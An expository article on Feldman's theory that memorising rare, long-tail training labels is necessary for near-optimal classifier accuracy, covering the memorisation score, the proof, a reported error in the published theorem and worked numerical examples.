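# Whether memorising rare examples is necessary for generalisation in long-tailed data

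## What it means to memorise a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers fit it to a training set of labelled pictures and measure its accuracy on a test set of pictures not used in training. Test accuracy is the usual measure of generalisation. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and it is often large for neural networks. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put typical training accuracy on image and text benchmarks at 95 to 100%, with test accuracy often between 50 and 80%. Recent networks show the same pattern. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer (a common type of image network) on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.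 It reached about 93% accuracy on the training images and about 67% on the test images.

Some of the labels behind that gap could not be predicted from the rest of the training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training fits mislabelled pictures and pictures with no discernible feature of their class. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog" and the trained network outputs "dog", it can only have learned that label from that training example. Networks have ample capacity for this. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture a random label, and a standard network still fitted 91% of the labels, with test accuracy no better than guessing.

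Classical learning theory gives no reason to want such fitting. It bounds test error by the training error plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model. Fitting one odd label removes only one training mistake but raises the complexity, so a well-tuned algorithm should not fit it. Feldman and Zhang note that machine learning courses teach memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Yet the networks with the best test accuracy fit nearly all their training labels, and so do some much older methods, such as random forests. The fitting might be a by-product of how people train these models, or the accuracy might depend on it.

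### The memorisation score

Anyone who wants to decide between those possibilities needs a definition that applies to a single label. Feldman's compares two training sets. Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $S$ a dataset of $n$ examples, $(x_i, y_i)$ one picture and its label, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same dataset with that example taken out. The memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

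where $h$ is the trained model and the probabilities range over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights.

In an invented example, a dataset includes a photograph of a heron against a dark sky, labelled "bird". Ten networks train on the full dataset, and nine of them label the heron correctly. Ten more train without the photograph, and two label it correctly. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5, so the heron's label qualifies. A robin on a lawn that all twenty networks label correctly scores zero, as does a picture that all twenty get wrong. A score is high only if networks usually label the example correctly when they train on it and usually fail when they don't, so high training accuracy alone is not a sign of memorisation. The score can be negative if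 adding an example makes its own label harder to predict, but Feldman expects this to be uncommon for practical algorithms.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, describe the score as self-influence. The influence of a training example on any other example is the same difference, measured in the other example's accuracy. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a paper on deep vision in scientific domains, still uses the score in this form, averaging it over examples to compare how strongly networks memorise in each domain. Computing the score exactly would take a fresh set of training runs for every example, so in practice everyone estimates it.

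### Why the average score equals the generalisation gap

Feldman's Lemma 4.2 ties the score to a quantity that every machine-learning paper already reports. Suppose the $n$ training examples are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and the test examples come from $P$ too. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P^n}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{S\sim P^n}[\text{training accuracy}] - \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P^{n-1}}[\text{test accuracy}].$$

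The proof takes the two halves of the score in turn. Averaging the left-hand probability over all examples gives the training accuracy, by definition. For the right-hand probability, consider what remains once example $i$ is gone: $n-1$ independent draws from $P$, and a model that has never met $x_i$. Since $x_i$ is itself an independent draw from $P$, it is a perfectly good test example for that model, and the average chance of a correct answer on it is the expected test accuracy after training on $n-1$ examples. Going from $n-1$ to $n$ changes that accuracy by a negligible amount, typically less than $1/n$. (The printed lemma has the two error terms on its right-hand side in reverse order, which flips the sign. The definition gives test error minus training error.)

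This argument does not depend on neural networks or on the data having a long tail. For the transformer of Becker and colleagues, it gives an average score of roughly 0.93 − 0.67 = 0.26. For the network with random labels, the average is about 0.91, which is close to the maximum, as expected when there is no pattern to learn.

An average score of 0.26 could mean that about a quarter of the pictures score 1 and the rest 0, or that every picture scores 0.26. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, which is one reason why Usynin and colleagues call it dated to define memorisation as the generalisation gap, as a number of earlier papers did. Their other reason is that memorising particular examples can raise test accuracy. That seems a good argument against treating memorisation as damage, but the average memorisation score still equals the generalisation gap. Usynin and colleagues use "overfitting"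 for something different, the point in training where accuracy on unseen data starts to fall after having risen. The gap and the average score can both grow while test accuracy is still rising, as long as training accuracy rises faster.

### Rare examples within one class

Feldman explains which labels get high scores by starting with the variation within a single class. Photographs of birds vary by species, by camera angle and by whether they show the bird close up, in foliage or in the sky. A group of similar pictures, such as owls from behind at dusk, is a subpopulation. A few subpopulations contain many photographs each, and a great many contain hardly any. If the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data, the distribution is long-tailed. The tail is visible where people have annotated such details. Feldman reproduces counts from SUN, an object-detection benchmark, that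 fall off in this way across the visibility patterns of buses and people. He adds that subpopulations need not match any category a person would name, because they depend on the representation that the learning algorithm uses. The theory therefore applies more widely, but it is harder to check because nobody can list the subpopulations beforehand.

A training example is a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation in the dataset. Singletons can come from groups with very different frequencies. Suppose the training set has 50,000 pictures, and pictures of owls from behind make up one in 50,000 of all the pictures the classifier will process. On average, the training set contains one of them. Feldman calls such an example atypical. Its group has a frequency of about $1/n$, so similar pictures will turn up again, and classifying them correctly adds about $1/n$ to accuracy. This gain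 is tiny for one group, but 10,000 groups of that size would make up a fifth of all pictures.

Suppose the training set also contains a bird photographed through a cracked lens, a kind of picture that occurs once in five million. It too is a singleton, but learning its label has almost no effect on test accuracy, so it is an outlier. A learner can't tell from the dataset whether this kind of picture or the owl from behind will come up again. The proof that failing to fit rare examples lowers accuracy depends on the learner being unable to tell them apart.

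Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, distinguish atypical examples, mislabelled examples and classes that are rare as a whole. Their "lobster" class contains ordinary lobsters, lobsters against distracting backgrounds, which they treat as atypical, and a crab mislabelled as a lobster, which they treat as noise. They criticise existing theory for grouping noise with atypicality. The criticism is fair for dataset cleaning, where the lobsters against distracting backgrounds should stay and the crab needs a new label. It has less force against Feldman, who argues that the training algorithm often lacks the information to separate atypical examples from noise. In his account, memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm when the picture belongs to a well-populated group, because the other labels in the group give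 the right answer. If the mislabelled picture is a singleton, its label may still be the best available guess.

### Label memorisation, verbatim recall and lookup

Research on language models mostly uses "memorisation" in a different sense, to mean the word-for-word recall of training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines verbatim memorisation as the exact reproduction of training data. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tabulate seven definitions from across the field. One of these, k-eidetic memorisation, covers strings that appear in at most *k* training examples and that some prompt can extract from the model. They also find that another definition, "exact memorization", amounts to accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and so cannot identify memorisation.

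Exact reproduction does not prove that a model has memorised a passage, because some text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens correctly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and about 24% as often for comparable passages outside it. They therefore propose measuring a baseline on text that the model cannot have memorised. Feldman's score also has a baseline, but it is measured by changing the training set and keeping the example fixed, rather than by testing the same model on different text.

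*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies Feldman's comparison to text by measuring how well a model predicts a document when the document is in the training set and when it is not. General knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France" adds little to a document's score, because thousands of other documents convey it. A model can therefore recite a sentence flawlessly even though each document containing it scores near zero. A model can also have a high score on an example it cannot reproduce, as with the classifier that has a score of 0.7 on the heron.

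A high memorisation score doesn't show that a model uses lookup, a mechanism that returns a stored answer for one particular input and is of no use for any other. Two invented programs illustrate this. The first is an ordinary classifier with an added table, which lists the exact pixels of every training picture next to its label and overrides the classifier whenever a picture matches. The second is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar stored one. (Usynin and colleagues describe the learning of such methods as storage followed by lookup, in a looser sense of the word.) Suppose both programs get the owl from behind wrong when it is missing from the training set and right when it is included, so its memorisation score is 1 in both. For a different owl from behind, the table is useless, but the nearest-neighbour program may well answer correctly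 because the stored owl is the closest match. The stored owl's influence on other pictures therefore differs between the programs, even though its memorisation score is the same.

A sequence model can store the same training facts in two ways. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) trains models on the connections of a graph. A model could store these in something like a table of connected pairs. It could also place the items in a space where their positions encode the connections, along with relations between items that never occurred together in training. Both solutions satisfy the training objective. The paper does not compute Feldman's score, so its result is about storage and not about rare labels, but it shows that saying a model memorised something does not specify how the model stored it.

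### Harmless, helpful or necessary

The weakest claim in this literature is that memorisation is harmless, meaning that a method can fit every training label and still reach the best possible test accuracy. Theoretical work on interpolating methods, which fit their training data perfectly, proves this under various conditions. Feldman and Zhang object that under the same conditions some standard method that does not interpolate also reaches the best possible accuracy. The theory shows that memorising need not reduce test accuracy, but it does not explain why the best classifiers memorise.

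Memorisation is helpful if a given algorithm on a given dataset does better on new data when it memorises certain labels than when something prevents it. Whether memorisation helps can therefore depend on the algorithm and the dataset. When Becker and colleagues added a penalty that suppresses memorisation, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images.

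Feldman claims that memorisation is necessary for near-optimal accuracy on long-tailed data, meaning that any algorithm that leaves too many rare labels unmemorised has an error measurably above the best attainable. An experiment on one network cannot establish this for every algorithm. That requires a proof, which in turn requires assumptions about the data. An example can also be helpful without being necessary, because necessity depends on the amount of data and on what other information the algorithm has. A network that had already learned about owls from another collection could label the owl from behind without training on it, so the example's memorisation score would be near zero and test accuracy would be the same. With ten times as much training data, the dataset would hold about ten such owls, and removing any one of them might make little difference.

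Feldman's theorem also concerns only how far a learner's error is from the optimum. Li and colleagues write that Feldman proved memorisation "unavoidable" for samples in the tail, which is too strong. Developers can avoid it, for instance by regularising heavily, and the theorem quantifies the resulting increase in error.

An experiment could still count against the necessity of memorisation on a particular dataset if a classifier that memorised little on average matched the best test accuracy reached with the same data. Average memorisation equals the generalisation gap, so such a classifier would have nearly equal training and test accuracy. Feldman knew of no such case in 2019. The best results without interpolation came from differentially private training, which limits the effect of any single example, and they fell well short of the state of the art. The ImageNet result of Becker and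 colleagues is a step towards such a case, since the gap narrowed while test accuracy rose. But their network's accuracy of 68.5% is far below that of the best ImageNet classifiers, so the result is only weak evidence about what near-optimal accuracy requires.

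## The proof that failing to fit rare examples costs accuracy

Feldman first proves his claim for a model in which inputs have no features, then extends it to images. In the first model, the domain is a set of $N$ points, each standing for a subpopulation, such as owls seen from behind. The model defines no similarity between points, so the only unknowns are how common each point is and what its label is.

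The frequencies come from a prior, which is a list $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)$ of possible frequencies. A long-tailed list has a few large entries and many small ones. Each point gets one entry, chosen at random and independently of the other points, and the chosen entries are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The result is a distribution $D$, where $D(x)$ is the probability that the next example is $x$. The learner may be given the list, but it isn't told which points are common.

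A function $f$ gives each point its true label, and $f$ is drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{F}$ over labelling functions, independently of $D$. The proof allows any $\mathcal{F}$, so the labels might follow a simple rule, or each might be set by a coin toss. The dataset is $n$ draws from $D$ with their labels, and the error is the probability that the trained model mislabels one more draw from $D$. Feldman averages this error over all the randomness, including the choice of $D$ and $f$.

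He needs to average over problems because a single fixed problem requires no training. A program that happens to contain the right labelling function makes no errors, even without data. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) make the same point about a similar set-up in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* A learner given the exact distribution could ignore its dataset and output an optimal classifier. Averaging over problems rules this out, since the algorithm has to do well without being given the problem in advance.

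The proof compares a learner's error with opt, the lowest average error that any algorithm can reach from $n$ examples. Opt is usually well above zero because some points never appear in the dataset. Classical theory tends to compare a learner with the best model in some class or with the perfect predictor. In the proof's setting, the perfect predictor has zero error, but no algorithm could find it from the data.

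### What one unfitted label costs

For a fixed dataset $Z$, let $q_x(Z)$ be the expected frequency of the point $x$ given $Z$, and let $e_x$ be the probability that the trained model mislabels $x$. Frequencies and labels were drawn independently, so the labels in $Z$ carry no information about frequencies. The learner's expected error is therefore $\sum_x q_x(Z)\,e_x$.

For a point in the dataset, the true label is known, because there is no noise so far. The best possible learner repeats that label and contributes nothing to the error at that point, while any other learner contributes $q_x(Z)\,e_x$. For a point outside the dataset, no learner can beat choosing the most probable label given the data. An optimal learner does both, so subtracting its error gives

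$$\mathrm{err}(A\mid Z) - \mathrm{opt}(Z) \;\ge\; \sum_{x \text{ in } Z} q_x(Z)\, e_x ,$$

with equality when $A$ also predicts optimally on the unseen points.

The model places no limit on complexity, so fitting one more label never worsens predictions on other examples. If the labels are correct, the best strategy is therefore to fit every example, and the optimal learner doesn't need to know the prior to do this. The inequality also holds when the optimal error is high, which matters because the benchmarks that prompted the question have high test error.

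The accuracy lost by getting a point $x$ wrong depends on $q_x(Z)$. This quantity is large for common points, but learners seldom get those wrong, so the interesting case is a point that appears once.

### The expected frequency of a point seen once

If a point has frequency $\alpha$, the chance that it appears exactly once in $n$ draws is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. By Bayes' rule, learning that a point appeared once means reweighting each possible frequency by this chance. The average frequency under the new weights is

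$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a single point under the prior, after the rescaling. The factor $n$ cancels. For a point that appears $\ell$ times, the same argument gives $\tau_\ell$, with $\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$ on top and $\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$ below.

Points much more common than $1/n$ almost never appear just once, and points much rarer than $1/n$ add very little to the numerator. So $\tau_1$ depends mainly on how much of the data comes from points with a frequency near $1/n$. Feldman's Lemma 2.6 shows that, for large $n$ and $N$, $\tau_1$ is at least $1/(5n)$ times the share of the data that comes from points with frequencies between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$. If that range is empty, $\tau_1$ can be negligible.

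His main result, Theorem 2.3, puts these averages into the inequality for unfitted labels. In its published form it reads

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \tau_\ell \cdot \mathrm{errn}(A,\ell)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{errn}(A,\ell)$ is the number of distinct points that appear $\ell$ times in the dataset and that the trained model gets wrong. Feldman also states it for each dataset separately, without the expectation.

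### An error in the published theorem

The theorem is false as stated. Its proof replaces $q_x(Z)$ with $\tau_\ell$, which depends only on how often $x$ appears in the dataset. But the counts of the other points can also change the expected frequency of $x$. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, preprint, October 2026) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

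The example has three points, three draws and the frequency list (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). For a point that appears once, $\tau_1$ is about 0.3317. If the dataset contains one point once and another twice, the expected frequency of the singleton is only about 0.3302. A learner that predicts optimally except that it mislabels the singleton in datasets of this shape loses about 0.3302 in expected accuracy each time, which is less than the theorem's minimum of about 0.3317.

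The mistake is in a lemma about the frequencies of the other points once the frequency of $x$ is fixed. Feldman's proof treats the other points as fresh draws from the list that share out the remaining probability. In the three-point example, a point can have a frequency of exactly 1/2 only if it drew 1/2 and both of the others drew 1/4, so the other two must be equally common. But two fresh draws from the list could be 1/4 and 1/2, which would make one point twice as common as the other.

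The discrepancy isn't always confined to the third decimal place, where it would matter little. Assylbekov and Takhanov construct lists for which $\tau_1$ exceeds the correct value by a factor that grows exponentially with $n$ and is already about 1,235 at $n = 32$. Multiplying the right-hand side by a universal constant therefore would not fix the theorem. Their lists are extreme, though. Each has three entries, two of which shrink exponentially as the dataset grows, and both the real loss and the claimed loss tend to zero.

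The inequality with $q_x(Z)$ is unaffected, and Assylbekov and Takhanov offer it as the exact replacement. They also prove two facts that rescue most of what the theorem was for. In any one dataset, all the singletons have the same expected frequency, because the prior treats all points symmetrically. And $\tau_1$ is still the right average across datasets: the expected total frequency of the singletons equals $\tau_1$ times their expected number. Combining these gives a bound with no gap in it. If a learner mislabels at least a fraction $\varphi$ of the singletons in every dataset, then

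$$\mathrm{err}(A) - \mathrm{opt} \;\ge\; \varphi \cdot \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons}].$$

In each dataset the loss is at least $\varphi$ times the singletons' expected total frequency, whichever of them the learner gets wrong, and averaging over datasets gives the result. A learner can get below this bound only by concentrating its mistakes in datasets where errors on singletons add little to the loss, as the learner in the counterexample does. There is no obvious reason why an ordinary training algorithm would do this. But Feldman claimed a bound for every algorithm, and Assylbekov and Takhanov leave open how far below it such a learner could get when the prior is realistic and long-tailed.

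*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) reuses the coefficient $\tau_1$ to bound the error of diffusion models, a type of image generator, when they don't fit singletons, so its bound needs the same check.

### A calculation with two frequencies

Feldman describes a prior with only two frequencies, which makes the trade-off easy to work out. There are $n/2$ points with frequency $1/n$ and $n^2/2$ points with frequency $1/n^2$, and each of two labels is equally likely at every point. The more common points are atypical in the sense used above, and the rarer ones are outliers. Half of the data comes from each group. The table gives calculated values, not measurements, for $n = 50{,}000$.

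| | Atypical points | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 25,000 | 1.25 billion |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Expected singletons | about 9,200 (0.18*n*) | about 25,000 (0.5*n*) |
| Total frequency of those singletons | 18.4% | 0.001% |

An atypical point appears exactly once with probability close to $1/e$, or 37%, which gives the 9,200. An outlier hardly ever appears twice, so nearly every outlier in the dataset is a singleton. Together the 34,200 singletons have a total frequency of 18.4%, so their average frequency $\tau_1$ is $0.184/(0.684n)$, or about $0.27/n$. (The general bound in Lemma 2.6 gives only $0.1/n$ here, since half of the data lies in the relevant range.)

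A learner that guesses on the singletons gets half of them wrong. This raises its error by half of 18.4%, or about 9 percentage points, from the optimum of about 34% to about 43%. Fitting every singleton removes this extra error, even though about 73% of the fitted labels are useless.

If the learner knew the true frequencies, it could fit the 9,200 atypical labels, ignore the 25,000 outliers and lose almost nothing. But it can't tell which are which from the dataset. Every singleton appears once, its label is a coin toss unrelated to its frequency, and the points have no other properties to go on, so each has the same 27% chance of being atypical. If the learner fitted only 9,200 singletons chosen at random, about 27% of them would be atypical, and it would recover about 2.5 of the 9 points. To recover all 9, it would have to fit the outliers as well.

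Feldman gives a loss of more than 13% for a learner that fits only half of this dataset. That matches the loss from mislabelling $0.5n$ singletons, since $0.27/n \times 0.5n$ is about 13.5%. Guessing their labels would halve the loss, because a guess is right half the time.

He also uses the example to show where standard theory goes wrong. Suppose a developer chooses how many labels to memorise by minimising a bound on test error computed from the dataset. Such bounds often use either empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, or leave-one-out stability, which measures how much the prediction on an example changes when that example is removed. With either, the developer would fit no singletons. This is because a bound that ignores the prior has to be correct even if every singleton is an outlier, in which case fitting them brings no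 benefit. Minimising a valid bound can therefore lead to a poor choice on long-tailed data.

Feldman's argument concerns only an example's label. Brown and colleagues prove a stronger result for some artificial tasks with long-tailed mixtures of subpopulations, where a near-optimal model may have to store almost all the information in certain training examples, including examples it could have ignored with a negligible loss of accuracy.

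### The same calculation for a Zipf distribution

Items in real long-tailed data have more than two distinct frequencies. In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of such data, the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Feldman works out the case of 50,000 points and 50,000 examples. The rarest point then has a frequency of about $0.09/n$, and about 17% of the examples (some 8,500) are singletons. $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, so an average singleton is about five times as common as the rarest point. This distribution has no sharp line between atypical points and outliers, and a singleton might come from almost anywhere in the lower part of the frequency range.

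The 8,500 singletons have a total frequency of about 8%. A learner that guesses on them is wrong nine times in ten if there are ten equally likely classes, which lowers its accuracy by about 7 percentage points, or about 4 if there are two classes. These figures don't depend on the faulty step in the theorem, because the learner guesses on every singleton in every dataset.

The optimal error with ten classes is about 15%, which also follows from the number of singletons. The probability that the next draw is new is close to the share of the sample that has appeared exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a classical result that *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) reviews. Here that share is 17%, so about 17% of test examples are points the learner has never seen. It can only guess their labels, and a guess among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, which gives an error of about 15%.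 Not fitting singletons raises the error to about 22%.

Assylbekov and Takhanov point out that the formula for $\tau_\ell$ has the same form as one in I. J. Good's 1953 paper on estimating how common a species is from how often it turns up in a sample. The statistical part of the long-tail theory is therefore old, and Feldman's contribution was to connect it to the accuracy lost when a model doesn't fit a training label.

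### From fitting a label to memorising it

Everything so far concerns fitting, meaning that the trained model gives the right label to its own training example. A learner can fit a singleton without memorising it if it can infer the label from the other examples. By the definition of the memorisation score, the chance of getting example $i$ wrong after training with it equals the chance of getting it wrong after training without it, minus its memorisation score.

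Suppose a rare example has ten equally likely labels and the rest of the data gives no information about which is correct. Without training on the example, any learner mislabels it 90% of the time on average. If regularisation or some other constraint keeps the example's memorisation score at 0.5 or below, the learner still mislabels it at least 40% of the time after training on it. Putting $\varphi = 0.4$ into the bound for the Zipf case gives an accuracy loss of at least 3.2 percentage points. Because the cap on memorisation applies in every dataset, the learner can't limit its mistakes to datasets where they add little to the loss.

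Labels can follow a simple rule and still be unpredictable to any practical algorithm, if finding the rule would take too long. Feldman notes that his results also apply in this case. Whether an algorithm must memorise the labels then depends on what it can compute, and a better algorithm might infer them from the other examples.

How much a cap on memorisation lowers accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Feldman considers a problem with ten classes, 5,000 points with Zipf frequencies and a cap of 0.5. The cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 training examples. With 10,000, the loss is about 3.5 percentage points, because more of the points with a useful frequency appear only once. Harder problems also increase the loss, which is about 3.1 percentage points when 50,000 examples are spread over 25,000 points. If a dataset combines two groups of people, one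 with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000, each with its own 5,000 points, the same cap lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

### Wrong labels

If some training labels are wrong, repeating them is no longer guaranteed to be right. Feldman's Theorem 2.4 covers this case for singletons. It weights the cost of not fitting a label $y$ by how much more probable that label is than its nearest rival, given the whole dataset:

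$$\mathrm{conf} = \max\Big\{0,\; \Pr[f(x)=y \mid Z] - \max_{y'\neq y}\Pr[f(x)=y' \mid Z]\Big\}.$$

(The paper prints "min" where the outer "max" should be. With "min" the quantity could never be positive, so the bound would be trivial.) The excess error is then at least the sum, over all singletons, of $\tau_1$ times this margin times the probability that the model disagrees with the given label. The theorem's proof repeats the faulty step of using $\tau_1$ as the singleton's expected frequency in every dataset. The inequality is correct if $q_x(Z)$ replaces $\tau_1$.

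If annotators replace 20% of labels with a class chosen at random from the ten, 18% of labels will be wrong, because a tenth of the replacements will be right by chance. Without other information about a singleton, its given label is correct with probability 0.82 and each alternative has probability 0.02, a margin of 0.8. The learner should therefore still fit every singleton's given label, which is by far the best available guess, even though around 1,500 of these labels are wrong in the Zipf example. Guessing at random on all the singletons would now reduce accuracy by about 5.8 percentage points, compared with 7.2 when the labels are clean.

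### From single points to whole subpopulations

The argument as it stands fails for real image data, because exactly the same picture never appears twice. Changing a model's output only on the exact training pictures therefore has practically no effect on test accuracy. One could alter a good classifier to mislabel every training picture, or give a bad one a table of the training labels so that it fits them all. Fitting the training data would then be unrelated to test accuracy.

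Feldman therefore returns to subpopulations, replacing each of the $N$ points with a group of pictures that share one label and assigning the frequencies to these groups. He then assumes that a model's prediction on a training example carries over to other members of its group, which he calls subpopulation coupling. Its strength for groups with $\ell$ training examples is a number $\lambda_\ell$ between 0 and 1. An algorithm has coupling $\lambda_\ell$ if the distributions of its predictions on a training example and on a random member of the same group differ by at most $1-\lambda_\ell$ in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). When $\lambda_\ell = 1$, the two distributions are identical.

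The assumption applies only to groups that appear in the dataset. A model's predictions can vary freely across a group that is absent from it, so the extension requires more than treating each group as a single point.

Theorem 3.2 repeats the earlier bound with each term multiplied by $\lambda_\ell$. If the model is certain to mislabel its training example, it must mislabel a random member of the same group with probability at least $\lambda_\ell$, which reduces accuracy in proportion to the group's expected frequency. If training produces a model that mislabels the example with probability $e$, the definition guarantees only that it mislabels a new member with probability at least $e - (1-\lambda_\ell)$, which can be smaller than $\lambda_\ell e$. The multiplied bound therefore holds for deterministic training and is approximately correct when $\lambda_\ell$ is close to 1. Assylbekov and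 Takhanov note that Theorem 3.2 also fails when each group contains a single point, since it then reduces to Theorem 2.3.

Coupling is simplest in a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. If every picture is closer to all members of its own group than to any picture from another group, the classifier gives a whole group the label of its training example, and $\lambda_1 = 1$. If the groups are looser, so that a training example determines the prediction for only part of its group, $\lambda_1$ is roughly the fraction of the group in that part.

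Theorem 3.5 shows that coupling occurs in linear classifiers with large margins. A linear classifier scores an input $x$ by its inner product with a weight vector $w$ and predicts the label from the sign of the score. The margin is the smallest absolute score on the training set after scaling for length. Feldman assumes that the algorithm achieves at least half of the largest possible margin and that $w$ is a weighted sum of the training examples. He also assumes that any two members of the same group have a cosine similarity of at least some $c \le 1/2$, and that each example is nearly perpendicular to every weighted sum of examples from other groups, with a cosine of at most $c^2/(8\sqrt{n})$.

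If a dataset contains only one example of an owl from behind, that example is a singleton. Examples from other groups are nearly perpendicular to it and can contribute almost nothing to its score. Under the margin requirement, that score must be at least $c/(4\sqrt{n})$ in size, so it has to come from the owl's own weight in the sum. A new owl from behind is also nearly perpendicular to the other groups, but its cosine with the first owl is at least $c$. The first owl's contribution therefore outweighs the rest, so the new owl's score has the same sign and the classifier gives both owls the same label. If the assumptions about the data hold with probability at least $1-\delta^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the dataset, the coupling $\lambda_1$ is at least $1-\delta$.

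The learner therefore labels owls it has never seen using the same weight that fits the stored owl's label. But the coupling can be zero for a lookup table of training pictures.

However, the conditions on the data can hold only if the inputs have more dimensions than the number of training examples, $n$. In Feldman's example, where groups are centred on random directions, he shows that it is enough for the number of dimensions to grow roughly as $n^2$, which is in the billions for 50,000 pictures. The internal representations of image classifiers typically have a few thousand dimensions at most. For neural networks, Feldman argues by analogy that coupling is likely too, because in the last hidden layer they behave to some extent like nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers. That is a reasonable expectation, but only experiments on trained networks can confirm it.

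## What the proof assumes and what other theory adds

Feldman assumes that a substantial share of the data comes from groups with frequencies near $1/n$, that the learner doesn't know how common each group is, that the other training examples don't reveal a rare example's label, and that a prediction on a training example carries over to the rest of its group. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the conclusion, but doesn't always remove the need to memorise.

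### Frequencies near 1/n

Lemma 2.7 covers data with common groups and extremely rare ones but nothing in between. Let $\beta$ be the share of the data that comes from groups rarer than some $\theta \le 1/(2n)$, and let $t = \ln(1/(\theta\beta)) + 2$. If no group has a frequency between $\theta$ and $t/n$, then $\tau_1$, the average frequency of a singleton's group, is at most $2\theta$. (One inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but the bound is correct.)

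With $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, $\theta = 1/(2n^2)$ and half of the data in the rare groups, the empty range runs from one in 5 billion to about one in 2,000. About 25,000 of the examples are singletons, but a learner that gets them all wrong loses at most $1/n$ in accuracy, or 0.002 percentage points. So fitting singletons can matter little even when there are many of them.

The distribution doesn't need common groups or outliers either. Brown and colleagues consider $N$ equally frequent groups and $N$ training examples. Each group has a frequency of $1/N$, about 37% of the examples are singletons, and every singleton is worth fitting. Whether memorisation is required depends on how a group's frequency compares with the size of the dataset, so the same distribution can require it at one size and not at another. Once the dataset grows to a modest multiple of $N \log N$ examples, it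 almost certainly contains no singletons.

The ten-class problem with Zipf frequencies and a memorisation score capped at 0.5 shows the same dependence. The first three rows of the table are Feldman's figures, and the last two extend his calculation to larger datasets.

| Groups | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the cap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 |
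| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 250,000 | under 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 5 million | 5 million | about 13% | 2.3 |

The extension uses the total frequency of the singletons, which for Zipf frequencies is about $e^{-n/(N H_N)}/H_N$, where $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. Multiplying this by 0.4, the smallest error rate on singletons that the cap allows, reproduces the extra error in the first three rows.

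If the number of groups stays at 5,000, more data eventually makes the cap harmless. But larger real datasets tend to include new rare groups, and if the number of groups grows with the dataset, the error added by the cap hardly falls. A smaller absolute increase in error can also be a larger relative one. The cap adds only 1.5 points in the second row, but that nearly doubles the error, whereas the 3.5 points it adds in the first row raise the error by less than a third.

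### Knowing which groups are rare

In the two-frequency example, a learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore the outliers. It would still have to memorise the atypical labels, because it has no other way to learn them and each adds about $1/n$ to accuracy. The assumption that frequencies are unknown therefore supports only the more surprising part of Feldman's claim, that a learner must memorise useless labels along with useful ones. With clean labels, knowing the frequencies wouldn't lower the best attainable error, only the number of labels a learner must memorise to reach it.

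Real learners probably have some of this knowledge, because photographs, unlike the points in the model, have an appearance. A crack across a picture is visible, and a learner might pick up that damaged pictures seldom closely resemble any in the test set. Li and colleagues describe diagnostics that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed for separating valid rare examples from outliers. One measures how far accuracy falls under small perturbations designed to cause errors, and another measures how much separately trained models disagree. Valid rare examples should have low values on both. If such signs are reliable, a learner could leave some outliers unfitted with little loss of accuracy, but it would still need to memorise valid rare examples such as the owl from behind.

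### Labels that other data can predict

The most important assumption is that a singleton's label is hard to predict from the other training examples, because otherwise there may be nothing to memorise. Let $p$ be the probability of the singleton's most likely label given those other examples. Feldman's Lemma 4.4 shows that a learner whose memorisation scores never exceed $\gamma$ mislabels the singleton with probability at least $1 - p - \gamma$ on average. With ten equally likely labels ($p = 0.1$) and $\gamma = 0.5$, this gives the 0.4 used above.

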